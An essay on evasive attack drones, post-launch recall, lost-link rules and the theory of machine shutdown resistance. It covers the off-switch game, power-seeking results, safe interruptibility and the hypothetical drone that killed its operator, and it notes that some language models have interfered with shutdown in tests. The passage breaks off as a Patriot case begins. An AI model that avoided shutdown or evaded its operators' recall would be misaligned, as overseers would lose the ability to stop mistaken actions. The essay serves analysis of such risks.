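Ukraine shoots down most slow attack drones with small interceptor drones. The first reports of targets dodging these interceptors involved reconnaissance drones. Around late 2024, a Ukrainian crew filmed a Russian ZALA 421 dropping to one side as the interceptor approached. Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs begin to maneuver away from threats* reports that the drone repeated the same movements each time, which suggests a pre-programmed response. A rear-facing camera or a detector of the interceptor's radio signal may have triggered it, but nobody has confirmed either.

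In summer 2025, Mezha's *Shaheds changed tactics to reduce the effectiveness of Ukrainian interceptors* reported that Shaheds, Russia's most common long-range attack drones, had begun to fly complex manoeuvres. By April 2026 they were reacting when interceptors came near, possibly using a camera, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's Shahed drones go evasive, Ukraine spots possible upgrade* (2026). Both reports rely on one source, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist and defence ministry adviser. He is well placed to know, but neither report compares hit rates with and without the manoeuvres.

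Russian claims are weaker still. One video supposedly shows a single reconnaissance drone escaping sixteen interceptors, but Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) says the video is most likely a compilation of footage from several drones, and notes that the clips usually end just as the interceptor arrives.

Speed has had a clearer effect than dodging. Interceptor crews usually approach from behind (Moskalenko, 2026, *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*), and an interceptor can't catch a faster target that way. In September 2026, Ihnat put the interception rate at about 60 percent for the new jet-powered Geran-5 and 95 percent for other drones (Hindustan Times, *Russia’s new jet-powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*). Ukraine stopped 76 percent of jet-powered drones on 3 November, though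 this is that day's figure alone. Nothing in the public reports of evasion in this war would require a game solution or a learned policy.

### What the owner can no longer foresee

A secret route is unpredictable to the enemy, but the drone's owner can share it with friendly air-defence crews, who then know to hold their fire when the drone appears at the planned place and time. The owner can't warn them in advance of a manoeuvre that responds to an interceptor, because it depends on what the enemy does. After dodging, the drone may turn up where friendly crews don't expect it. If it malfunctions and they try to shoot it down, it may dodge their fire too.

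Evasion also makes the effects of a strike harder for planners to predict. Suppose they time a strike on a depot for an hour when its workers have gone home. Evasion takes time and fuel, so the drone may arrive after the next shift has started, or come down short of the depot in a place nobody assessed.

They can limit this by confining manoeuvres to a corridor and a time window. For a learned policy, separate software that can override the policy's commands should enforce the limit. A training penalty, like the one Gavin and colleagues imposed for leaving the arena, makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. However, an enemy who works out where a narrow corridor runs has much less sky to search.

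## Recalling or stopping a weapon after launch

If a drone may dodge even friendly fire, its owner needs another way to end the attack. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control that designers build into a weapon from control that a person exercises by stopping an attack under way. Timers and boundaries belong to the first kind, and recall orders to the second.

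### Sending an order to stop

A radio recall works only if someone notices that the attack has become a mistake, someone with authority decides to end it, and the order arrives while the weapon can still turn away. CSIS reported a delay of two to three seconds. If the pilot takes another two seconds to react, a drone at 100 km/h flies 110 to 140 m between a civilian stepping into view and the order arriving. Jamming can block the order, or blank the pilot's screen so that nobody sees that one is needed.

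An optical fibre can carry a recall command just as it carries steering commands, and so can the wire behind some older guided missiles. If the cable snaps, contact is lost for good, whereas a radio link may return when the drone leaves the jammed area. A drone on a cable therefore also needs a rule for what to do when it loses its link.

On test ranges, a range-safety officer tracks a missile and can transmit a command that sets off explosives on board. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, mentions that one officer destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle exploded, and another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile during a test. The method requires continuous tracking, a transmitter within range and an empty area below for the debris. It fails if the officer decides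 too late, and nobody can reverse the destruction.

Operational nuclear missiles carried nothing similar, and Frankel, a physicist, wanted them to. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon launched by accident. Almost twenty years later, the United States still had no system in service that could do this in flight. An intercontinental missile soon flies out of range of ground transmitters, so the order to disable or destroy it would have to go through satellites. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be strong enough. The main costs would be the satellites and the changes to the warheads.

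In March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile. Inkstick's *Can you hack a nuke* recounts that it flew southwest for about 100 km, turned, crossed into Pakistan and flew on for several minutes before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. It had no nuclear warhead, but Pakistan did not know that and scrambled its jets. This is a documented case of a missile that nobody stopped, not of a stop order that failed. Failed stop orders are hard to document in war because a strike that went ahead after a failed recall looks like any other strike to an outside observer.

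### Limits inside the weapon

A timer disarms or destroys the weapon after a set period. It needs a clock, electrical power and a working disarming mechanism, and jamming cannot stop it. If planners set the period too short, a headwind can delay the weapon so much that the timer runs out before it reaches its target. If they set it too long, the weapon may attack using information that is hours old.

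A programmed boundary forbids attacks outside a set area, but it is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. If the weapon's inertial navigation may have drifted by 1.8 km, planners would have to draw the boundary 1.8 km inside each edge of a 10 km square to be sure the weapon stays within the square. That leaves a square 6.4 km wide, or 41 percent of the original area. Satellite navigation removes the drift, but an enemy who spoofs it can make the weapon calculate that it is inside the boundary when it is outside.

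Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless when an internal condition is met. In the simplest version, the battery runs down, leaving the fuse without the electricity it needs to fire. More elaborate versions check for faults and disarm the weapon if a sensor fails. These checks detect only the faults that engineers anticipated. If the camera is working but the software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, there is no fault signal.

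In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) recommend limits on time and area as a partial remedy for mistaken attacks that nobody can halt. They add that whoever sets the limits must have some idea of what mistakes the system could make and how serious they would be.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to end the attack or get new input from an operator. If jamming blocks that input, the weapon must end the attack.

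### Proving that a stop order is genuine

An enemy could forge a stop order, so the weapon has to authenticate the order by checking that it came from the owner. In Frankel's design, the missile and the control centre hold the same secret random number, and the missile destroys itself if it receives that number. A 32-bit number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepts at most 100 attempts per flight, an enemy who guesses at random succeeds about once in 43 million flights.

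Theft of a code is a more serious danger than guessing. An enemy could also record a genuine order and replay it to another weapon, so each weapon needs its own code. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly and splitting them between several centres. If three centres each hold a part and any two parts are enough, a spy in one centre cannot assemble the code. If each centre is out of contact 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the owner can reach at least two of them 97 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if there were only two centres and the order needed both.

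Every safeguard adds a way for a genuine order to fail. If a control centre changes its codes and one weapon misses the update, that weapon will reject its owner's order as a forgery. In a coalition, an allied unit may see a weapon flying towards its position but lack a valid code, or use radios with a different message format. It then has to ask the owner's headquarters for a recall, which may take longer than the rest of the flight. The owner could share the codes beforehand, but each new holder might leak them. If each of ten holders has a 1 percent chance of leaking the codes, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10 percent.

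Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles. The writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, explains that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to set off all the devices in flight. Frankel saw no scientific or cryptographic basis for such a refusal. His arithmetic does rule out an enemy guessing the code, but he conceded that nobody can reduce the risk of espionage to zero.

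For that reason he added a "disable code", which the owner could send after deciding irrevocably to attack. It permanently switches off the missile's destruct mechanism, so the destruct code no longer works for the owner or for anyone who has stolen it.

Only the owner can stop the missile before it receives the disable code, and nobody can afterwards, because it then has no channel for a stop order. An enemy's false orders fail in both cases, but once the missile has received the code, the owner can no longer correct a mistake discovered after launch. The missile does not act to prevent its own shutdown in either case.

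### What a weapon does when no order arrives

Authentication cannot help if the enemy blocks the order. The weapon then follows its lost-link rule, and each of the usual rules has a drawback.

Returning requires enough fuel and working navigation, and it brings a live warhead towards the owner's troops. Loitering gives the link time to recover, but it exposes the weapon to air defences and only postpones the choice until fuel runs low. A weapon that aborts comes down in a place chosen beforehand or self-destructs, and the owner usually loses it. Continuing lets the attack go ahead but removes the chance to correct a mistake.

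Engineers also have to decide how long a loss of signal must last before the rule applies. At 100 km/h, a drone flies about 280 m during a ten-second threshold, which is more than half of the last 500 m to the target. A half-second threshold would end many attacks because a hill or a brief dropout interrupted the signal.

In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission independently when communications are poor or absent. This favours stopping when contact is lost. But they also observe that although halting in unfamiliar conditions suits many civilian machines, inaction in defence can itself be a mission failure, which favours continuing.

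A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the enemy jams the link in 60 percent of missions, and the target proves to be wrong in 5 percent, independently of the jamming. Out of 1,000 missions:

| | Right target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Link works | 380 | 20 |
| Link jammed | 570 | 30 |

The operator can stop the 20 wrong attacks that would occur while the link works. If the weapon is set to continue when the link is lost, 30 missions, or 3 percent, end in a wrong attack that nobody can stop. Setting it to stop instead prevents those 30 attacks, but also prevents 570 attacks on right targets, or 57 percent of all missions. The calculation overstates the benefit of a link because it assumes that an operator with a working link notices every wrong target.

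Stopping therefore gives up 19 right attacks for each wrong one it prevents. It is the better rule if a wrong attack does more than 19 times as much harm as a right attack does good. If a proportion q of the jammed missions have wrong targets, the break-even ratio is (1 − q)/q. This ratio doesn't depend on how often jamming occurs, which affects how many missions the rule applies to but not which rule is better.

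The example also shows why loitering can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. If the link returns in half of the jammed missions before the fuel runs out, and air defences shoot down none of the waiting drones, both losses are halved. Stopping then loses 28.5 percent of missions, and continuing leads to a wrong attack in 1.5 percent.

The assumption of independence fails when an enemy who jams the link also deceives the weapon's sensors. The operator then loses the link in the missions where a second look is most useful. If the overall share of wrong targets stays at 5 percent, but the rate is 8 percent under jamming and 0.5 percent elsewhere, continuing under jamming leads to a wrong attack in 4.8 percent of missions, and the break-even ratio falls from 19 to 11.5. If decoys raised the rate under jamming to 20 percent, 12 percent of all missions would end in a wrong attack that nobody could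 recall, and the ratio would be 4.

A target under jamming may instead be more likely to be genuine, because an army with few jammers will place them beside its most valuable equipment. Without data from the particular front, a planner who assumes that jamming is unrelated to whether a target is genuine could overestimate or underestimate the chance that it is.

The enemy can also adapt to the rule a weapon follows when it loses contact, by jamming more if the weapon stops and using more decoys if it continues. Neither rule is safe in general. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts some risk in its directive, which defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives.

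A recall function may also make people more willing to launch. Frankel argued that a destruct option would give leaders who had fired back at a reported nuclear attack about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real. He mentioned the objection that a president might "play chicken" with missiles he expected to call off, but thought it unrealistic given 40 years of nuclear history. The objection is stronger for cheap drones, which commanders launch every day. A commander may send one against a doubtful target only because he expects to be able to recall it, and jamming may then prevent the recall.

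### Weapons sold with a recall function

Many loitering munitions have a recall function, according to their makers. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types that at least 16 states had acquired. Companies advertise that operators of most loitering munitions authorise each strike, watch it through a two-way data link and can abort or "wave off" the attack if conditions change. Bode and Watts contrast these with the older Harpy, which many people describe as an autonomous weapon, although it is unclear whether any army has used it that way.

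Harpy's successors from the same company, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), let an operator abort an attack after launch. IAI's sales brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes a weapon under remote human supervision that "may be aborted if required". The smaller Mini Harpy can find radars by their transmissions, as Harpy does, and also has a camera for its operator. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes IAI as promising control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage".

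These claims show that the makers designed an abort function, but not that it works under attack. The Harop brochure responds to communication problems by citing immunity to satellite navigation jamming, but an abort order travels over the data link. Bode and Watts say gaps in the public record fundamentally limit what outsiders can know about the quality of human control over these weapons.

### The comparison with shells and fire-and-forget missiles

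Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and militaries have used fire-and-forget munitions, which guide themselves after launch, since the 1940s. The American think tank CNAS (2021) cites the BAT, a radar-guided glide bomb first used against ships in 1945. If these weapons are acceptable, a drone that nobody can recall may seem to raise no new problem.

According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), for most of the history of distance weapons, a shot still landed even if circumstances changed between launch and impact. People regarded the resulting harm as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired had done the best they could with the capability and knowledge they had.

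In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) warns the Pentagon not to "fixate" on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and wants it to define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement process. He is right that an abort button is a poor test of control, because it is of little use to an operator who cannot see the target or has two seconds to react.

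A shell or a fire-and-forget missile leaves little time for the judgment made at launch to go out of date. A shell is in the air for a minute or so and lands near the point the gunners chose. A fire-and-forget missile homes in by itself, but under the American directive, crews who use one as a semi-autonomous weapon rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on.

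A long search removes that protection. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions* sums up Harop's concept as "shoot first and then seek a target". DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies* says that Harpy can fly for up to nine hours and seek targets in a designated area. According to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*, it can strike any radar there as soon as someone turns the radar on. The commander at launch knows the type of target but not which radar will appear, where it will be or who will be nearby.

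Suppose that changes that would make an attack wrong occur in the search area at random times, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one such change during a flight of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 0.2 percent for a shell that flies for one minute and 59 percent for a weapon that searches for nine hours.

A larger search area has a similar effect. If one object in every 100 km² resembles the target closely enough to fool the weapon, a seeker that looks at 1 km² has about a 1 percent chance of having one in view, while a weapon that searches 100 km² will come across one on average. The numbers are invented, but the direction is consistent with Bode and Watts's finding that as loitering munitions with sensor-based targeting fly further and for longer, it becomes less predictable where, when and against whom they use force.

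The moral excuse also depends on whether recall was possible. Nobody blames a gunner for failing to recall a shell, because he couldn't have. An army that chooses a nine-hour weapon without a data link, when similar weapons have one, has decided to do without recall. It may have good reasons, since a link costs money, can reveal the weapon's position and may fail anyway. Those reasons still need to be weighed against the risk, even though armies have long used artillery shells they couldn't recall.

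The comparison with shells is therefore sound for a drone that loses contact in the last 18 seconds of its flight to a truck that its pilot picked. It becomes weaker the longer a weapon searches on its own and the more area it covers. Planners can make the comparison somewhat stronger by limiting the search with a timer. In the example above, cutting the search from nine hours to twenty minutes lowers the chance of a relevant change from 59 percent to about 3 percent. But a shorter search also gives up a military advantage, because a weapon that circles for nine hours can force radar crews to keep their sets switched off all that time.

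## Does resisting shutdown require agency or sentience?

Nobody can call off a weapon that circles for nine hours without a data link, because no order reaches it. Its resistance is passive, meaning that it continues because a stop order never arrives or because nothing on board responds to one, not because it refuses to stop. A weapon would resist actively if it did something because that made a stop less likely, for example if it chose a route because its operator could not contact it there.

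Passive resistance requires only a working guidance system and a shutdown order that is missing, blocked or ignored. Whether active resistance requires a mind, or at least agency, is harder to settle. Philosophers and engineers have argued about purpose in machines since the Second World War, and a weapon was one of their first examples.

### Purpose as error correction

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave the classic account of how a machine can have a purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane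 would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". A clock is not purposeful in this sense. Its makers had a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final condition. A gun isn't purposeful either, since it works just as well when fired at random.

The torpedo differs because it uses signals from the target to reduce its error, which is called negative feedback. Suppose it points 10 degrees to the left of a ship and each correction removes half of the remaining error. The error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 15 degrees on the right, then 22.5 on the left, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described such growing oscillations and compared them to the tremor of patients with damage to the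 cerebellum, who spill water when they try to bring a glass to their mouths.

The account considers only an object's inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. It deliberately leaves out what is inside the object, so it applies to torpedoes and cats alike. The essay acknowledges deep structural differences between organisms and machines, but neither those differences nor experience plays any part in its definition of purpose.

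### Taylor's objection and the reply

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the definitions far too loose, since they imply that a motionless object shows "behavior" if the things around it move. He also argued that nobody can identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo hits a hull, explodes and leaves debris. On Taylor's view, people single out the ship as the goal because they know what the navy that fired the torpedo wanted. He later proposed that purposive behaviour requires a desire and a belief, though a person may never have thought about the belief, as when a man believes his chair will hold him.

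Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver.

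*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) recounts how a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. If the designer's wishes fixed the weapon's goal, its goal would still be to kill the enemy, even though its corrections steer it towards bystanders. A description of the weapon that leaves out this behaviour is useless to anyone nearby.

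That answers Taylor for weapons that reach something, but it works less well for weapons that miss. Tugby describes the theory that grew from the 1943 essay in terms of plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances along the way. But a missile that always overshoots never reaches the outcome, so its behaviour fits many possible goals, just as a cat crouching at an empty mousehole might be waiting for a mouse or a bird.

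The obvious fix is to ask what the system would have done in other circumstances. Engineers can test this on a simulated missile by moving the target and checking whether the flight path follows. Tugby argues that the most obvious ways of turning this idea into a definition of goal-directedness either run into counterexamples or become empty, and he explores treating goal-directedness as a real property of a system that cannot be reduced to its behaviour. Even without a satisfactory definition, the simulation shows what a particular weapon's corrections track.

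### The heat-seeking missile

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how an observer can best predict a machine's behaviour, rather than what the machine really is. He distinguished three strategies. An observer who takes the physical stance calculates from the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it. One who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as having beliefs and desires, and works out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts counts as a believer, and that there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

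A heat-seeking missile steers towards a certain pattern of heat, so it should follow a burning flare dropped by an aircraft if the flare matches that pattern better than the aircraft does. Someone who assumes that the missile "wants to hit the aircraft" would expect it to keep following the aircraft. They could correct the prediction by adding that the missile "believes the flare is the engine", but they would have to know the design to know which belief to add. For a simple weapon, the intentional stance is therefore a convenient shorthand at best. It is more useful for a chess program, because a player can anticipate the program's moves much better by assuming that it is trying to win than by trying to trace its calculations.

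Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has used the same example of a heat-seeking missile to argue about the risks of AI. He and the institute point out that a person being chased by one would not be reassured to hear that machines cannot have goals. The missile is a threat because it corrects its course towards that person, whether or not it is conscious.

This argument is right about pursuit, and it shows that a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything. It doesn't show that a machine will resist being switched off. A heat-seeking missile with a working self-destruct receiver would blow up on command in the middle of a chase, and nothing in its guidance system would counteract the command. The argument would extend to resistance only if the machine could change its behavior in response to an impending shutdown.

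### A stricter notion of agency

The feedback account also covers things that hardly anyone would call agents, such as the flush toilet tank that *The Engineering of Purpose* uses to explain feedback. A float opens a valve when the water falls and closes it when the water rises again, so the tank refills to the same level even if someone lets out only part of the water. The tank is plastic and persistent in Tugby's sense. If that makes it an agent, we learn very little about a weapon by calling it an agent too.

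A stricter notion of agency requires a system to represent possible outcomes and choose between actions by their expected consequences. A chess program does this, but the torpedo and the toilet tank do not, because they only respond to a present error. Lundgren and Wood had an even stricter notion in mind when they objected to calling weapons agents. It requires the system to understand reasons and answer for what it does, which a chess program does not do.

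A weapon's passive resistance doesn't depend on the middle notion or the last. Predicting the weapon's behavior depends on the middle one, because a system that compares consequences can include its own shutdown among them. Responsibility depends on the last one, because calling a weapon an agent makes it easier to suggest that the weapon shares the blame for a wrong attack.

### What planning adds

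Suppose a planning program can bring about four final outcomes, all equally easy to reach, and one of them is its own shutdown. Someone assigns each outcome a random reward, drawn in the same way for all four. Shutdown has the highest reward one time in four. The rest of the time, the program does best by avoiding shutdown, even though nobody gave it a reward for surviving.

Listing the possibilities gives the same answer. The rewards 9, 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 9 in six of them. With ten outcomes, shutdown would be best only one time in ten. Avoiding shutdown leads to a higher reward in most cases because it leaves more outcomes available. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the reward for shutdown averages 0.5, while the best of the other three averages 0.75.

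Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined power roughly as the average value a planner can achieve across many possible objectives, and reshuffled rewards as in the example with 24 assignments. One action may lead to a set of long-run outcomes, while another leads to a copy of that set plus other outcomes. The second action is then at least as good under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Since shutdown leads to a single outcome, avoiding it is usually optimal.

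The proof relies on strong assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, and the planner has an exact model of how they follow from one another and finds the best possible policy. For the results about shutdown, the planner must also give rewards in the distant future almost as much weight as present ones. Treating "most ways of shuffling the rewards" as a probability also requires that the rewards are drawn without favouring any outcome.

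Weapons in the field don't satisfy these assumptions. A camera-guided drone computes a steering error many times a second but doesn't plan, and its designers didn't draw its objective at random. If they gave 10 points for shutting down on command and capped every other outcome at 9, an optimal planner would comply every time. The theorem counts possible objectives but doesn't show how often engineers, or a training process, will produce each one. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect planning and extended the result to many less capable decision-makers. The objection about random objectives still stands, because designers choose what to reward.

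A one-way attack drone is destroyed when it succeeds, so self-preservation is an odd goal to attribute to it. If a planner controlled such a drone, avoiding a stop before impact might help it complete its task, but surviving the attack would not. The term "survival instinct" therefore misdescribes why it might resist shutdown.

The theorem is best read as a warning about careless design. Someone who builds a capable planner and gives it an objective without accounting for shutdown should not expect the planner to allow shutdown. The theorem is weak evidence about any weapon now in service.

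### When a planner gains from an off switch

A planner can also have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with a model of a robot uncertain about what a human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Take an attack that is worth +10 if the target is right, which has a probability of 0.7, and −20 if it is wrong, which has a probability of 0.3. Attacking at once is worth

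0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average. Switching off is worth 0. If a well-informed human can veto the attack, she stops the wrong ones and lets the right ones go ahead, so waiting for her decision is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

A planner whose reward is these values therefore does best by leaving the veto in place, because the off switch lets the human stop the attack based on information that the machine doesn't have.

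The gain depends on the veto getting through. If it arrives with probability p and the attack otherwise goes ahead, the option is worth 1 + 6p. With jamming in 60 percent of missions, as in the earlier example of lost-link rules, p is 0.4 and the value falls from 7 to 3.4. If jamming blocks every veto, the value falls to 1, the same as attacking without asking. A planner whose model included this total jamming would no longer gain anything by protecting the switch, even though its objective had not changed.

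The human must also be reasonably good at judging targets. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the target is right or wrong, the option is worth 7 − 13e, and her veto stops being useful when e reaches about 46 percent. The machine's uncertainty matters just as much. If its software puts the probability of a right target at 1, it calculates the attack's value as 10 with or without the veto, so by that calculation the veto adds nothing. If the software is overconfident, this is the case where her veto would have been needed.

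No public account describes a fielded weapon that reasons this way about its owner's wishes. The arithmetic is more useful to the owner, who can use it before launch to work out how much a recall channel is worth. In this example, the channel is worth 6 points per mission if it always works and nothing if it never does.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system that learns from experience might come to avoid interruptions without anyone intending it. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their model, an overseer occasionally takes control of a learning system and forces it to act differently. They asked which learning rules lead the system to the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions.

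Suppose a simulated drone can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 8. On half the flights along the short route, an overseer takes control and sends the drone home, which scores 0. The learning rule Sarsa bases the value of a position on the actions actually taken from there, including forced ones. It therefore values the short route at (10 + 0)/2 = 5, and the drone learns to take the long route. Q-learning bases the value on the best action available, even if the overseer prevents the drone from taking it. It still values the short route at 10, so the drone keeps using it.

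Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense if interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa is not, but a small change makes it safely interruptible by having it learn from the action the system would have chosen rather than the one the overseer forced on it. They also showed that even an idealised learner, far more powerful than any real computer, could be made safely interruptible.

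The result applies only when an overseer temporarily replaces the system's actions and the interruption is not part of the environment the system learns from. If a stop is instead an ordinary event in that environment, after which the system receives no more reward, Q-learning will learn to avoid it like any other loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover a planner that already has an accurate model of its off switch. For weapons, the result matters mainly during training, because shutdown avoidance learned in simulation would remain in the software at launch.

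### Three conditions for active resistance

These results fit into a single formula. Let q be the chance that a stop takes effect if the system does nothing about it, and r the chance if the system interferes. C is the value that the objective gives to continuing after the owner has ordered a stop, S is the value it gives to being stopped, and k is the cost of interfering. Leaving the stop alone is worth (1 − q)C + qS. Interfering is worth (1 − r)C + rS − k. By subtraction, the gain from interfering is

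(q − r)(C − S) − k.

A system can act on this gain only if it represents the stop internally, so that a coming stop can change its choice. It must also be able to affect the stop, which makes q larger than r, and its objective must reward continuing more than being stopped, which makes C larger than S. If any of these conditions fails, the system has no reason to resist actively. Even if all of them hold, it will do so only when the gain exceeds what it loses by resisting.

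Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the machine and stopping is worth 0. If interference cuts the chance of a stop from 30 percent to 10 percent but reduces the value by 1, the machine gains 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 by interfering. The result is different in the off-switch game, where a veto from a well-informed human indicates that the target is wrong. Continuing is then worth −20 and stopping is worth 0, so the gain from interfering is 0.2 × (−20) − 1 = −5, and the machine does better to obey.

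| | Is the stop represented? | Can the system affect it? | Does the objective reward continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | No | Only by accident | It compares no outcomes |
| Camera-guided drone | At most as a command or a lost link | Only by accident | It compares no outcomes |
| Planning agent | If its model includes the stop | If it has a suitable action | If it scores a stop below completion |

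A torpedo that trails a command wire might snap the wire in a sharp turn. That would prevent a recall, but the torpedo turned because of the target's position and would have made the same turn if no recall had been possible. A camera-guided drone that dives behind a hill loses its link in the same way. Its software may store whether the link is working, because the lost-link rule depends on it, but the tracking software doesn't choose dives in order to break the link. Both weapons can resist shutdown very effectively, but their resistance is passive rather than active.

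For a planning agent, each answer depends on what its designers did. Route-planning software might learn from records of past missions and score routes by how often they led to a completed attack. If the records list operator aborts as failures, routes with poor radio contact will score higher than they should, because operators could abort fewer attacks there. The software would then steer drones toward areas where operators have trouble reaching them, even though it contains no explicit concept of an operator. "Represented" therefore has to include such indirect traces in learned scores. Designers who noticed this fault could prevent it by leaving aborted missions out of the score.

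Setting S equal to C removes the incentive to resist being stopped, since the system then scores being stopped as highly as continuing. But it also removes any incentive to keep the stop mechanism working. If repairing a faulty receiver lowered the system's score even slightly, the system would leave it broken. Designers would have to make the stop mechanism work independently of the planner, or reward the planner for maintaining it.

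None of the three conditions requires experience. C and S are numbers that a program compares, like the scores a chess program gives to positions. Wanting to continue may require the ability to feel, in which case the planner doesn't want anything, but it still makes the same choice. Whether shutdown harms the weapon would depend on sentience, but that is a separate question from whether the owner can shut it down.

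Actively resisting shutdown requires something close to the middle notion of agency, in which a system selects actions by their consequences, either while it runs or during its training. But people can lose control of a weapon that lacks even that. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that they can lose it to systems far below superintelligence. For example, an owner who learns that a torpedo is heading for the wrong ship has a new goal, to spare that ship. If no order can reach the torpedo, the owner has lost control of the outcome, even though the torpedo has no more agency than the float valve in a toilet tank.

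### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known example of a weapon actively resisting control never happened. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of its May 2023 conference in London, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving final approval. The drone earned points for destroying sites. When the operator withheld approval, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

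News organisations around the world reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and in early June the society added a correction to its summary. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

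As a thought experiment, it meets all three conditions. The drone's environment includes the operator's refusals, the drone can attack their source, and it earns points only for destroyed sites. Suppose the operator refuses 30 percent of strikes and each site is worth 10 points. Killing the operator then gains the drone an average of 3 points per site. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator makes that a bad choice, but destroying the tower prevents the same refusals and carries no penalty.

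The example works only because its inventor built in every condition it needs. A drone could not gain anything by silencing its operator if it earned points only for approved attacks, if it couldn't attack its own side, or if its weapon needed a positive signal before it could fire. The example shows that active resistance is logically consistent, but it gives no evidence of how often real weapons would meet these conditions.

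The evidence of real software resisting shutdown comes from outside the military. In some published tests, language models have interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a task, although researchers disagree about why. Public reports of drones in Ukraine describe no weapon that does anything similar.

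## When the weapon follows its instructions and the instructions are wrong

The trainers in Hamilton's thought experiment also wanted obedience but rewarded the system only for destroying sites. This is a specification error, a gap between what a system is specified to do and what its designers want. Real weapons have had such errors with no planning software on board and no enemy deceiving them.

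Four kinds of error can make a weapon's instructions conflict with what its owner wants. A numerical fault can make the value the computer calculates drift from the quantity its rules refer to. A target description can be so broad that it also fits things nobody meant to attack. The rules can lack a safety condition that would stop the weapon when its makers would have wanted it stopped. A training objective can be badly chosen, so that the behaviour that scores best differs from the behaviour its designers hoped for.

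### A clock that lost a third of a second

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

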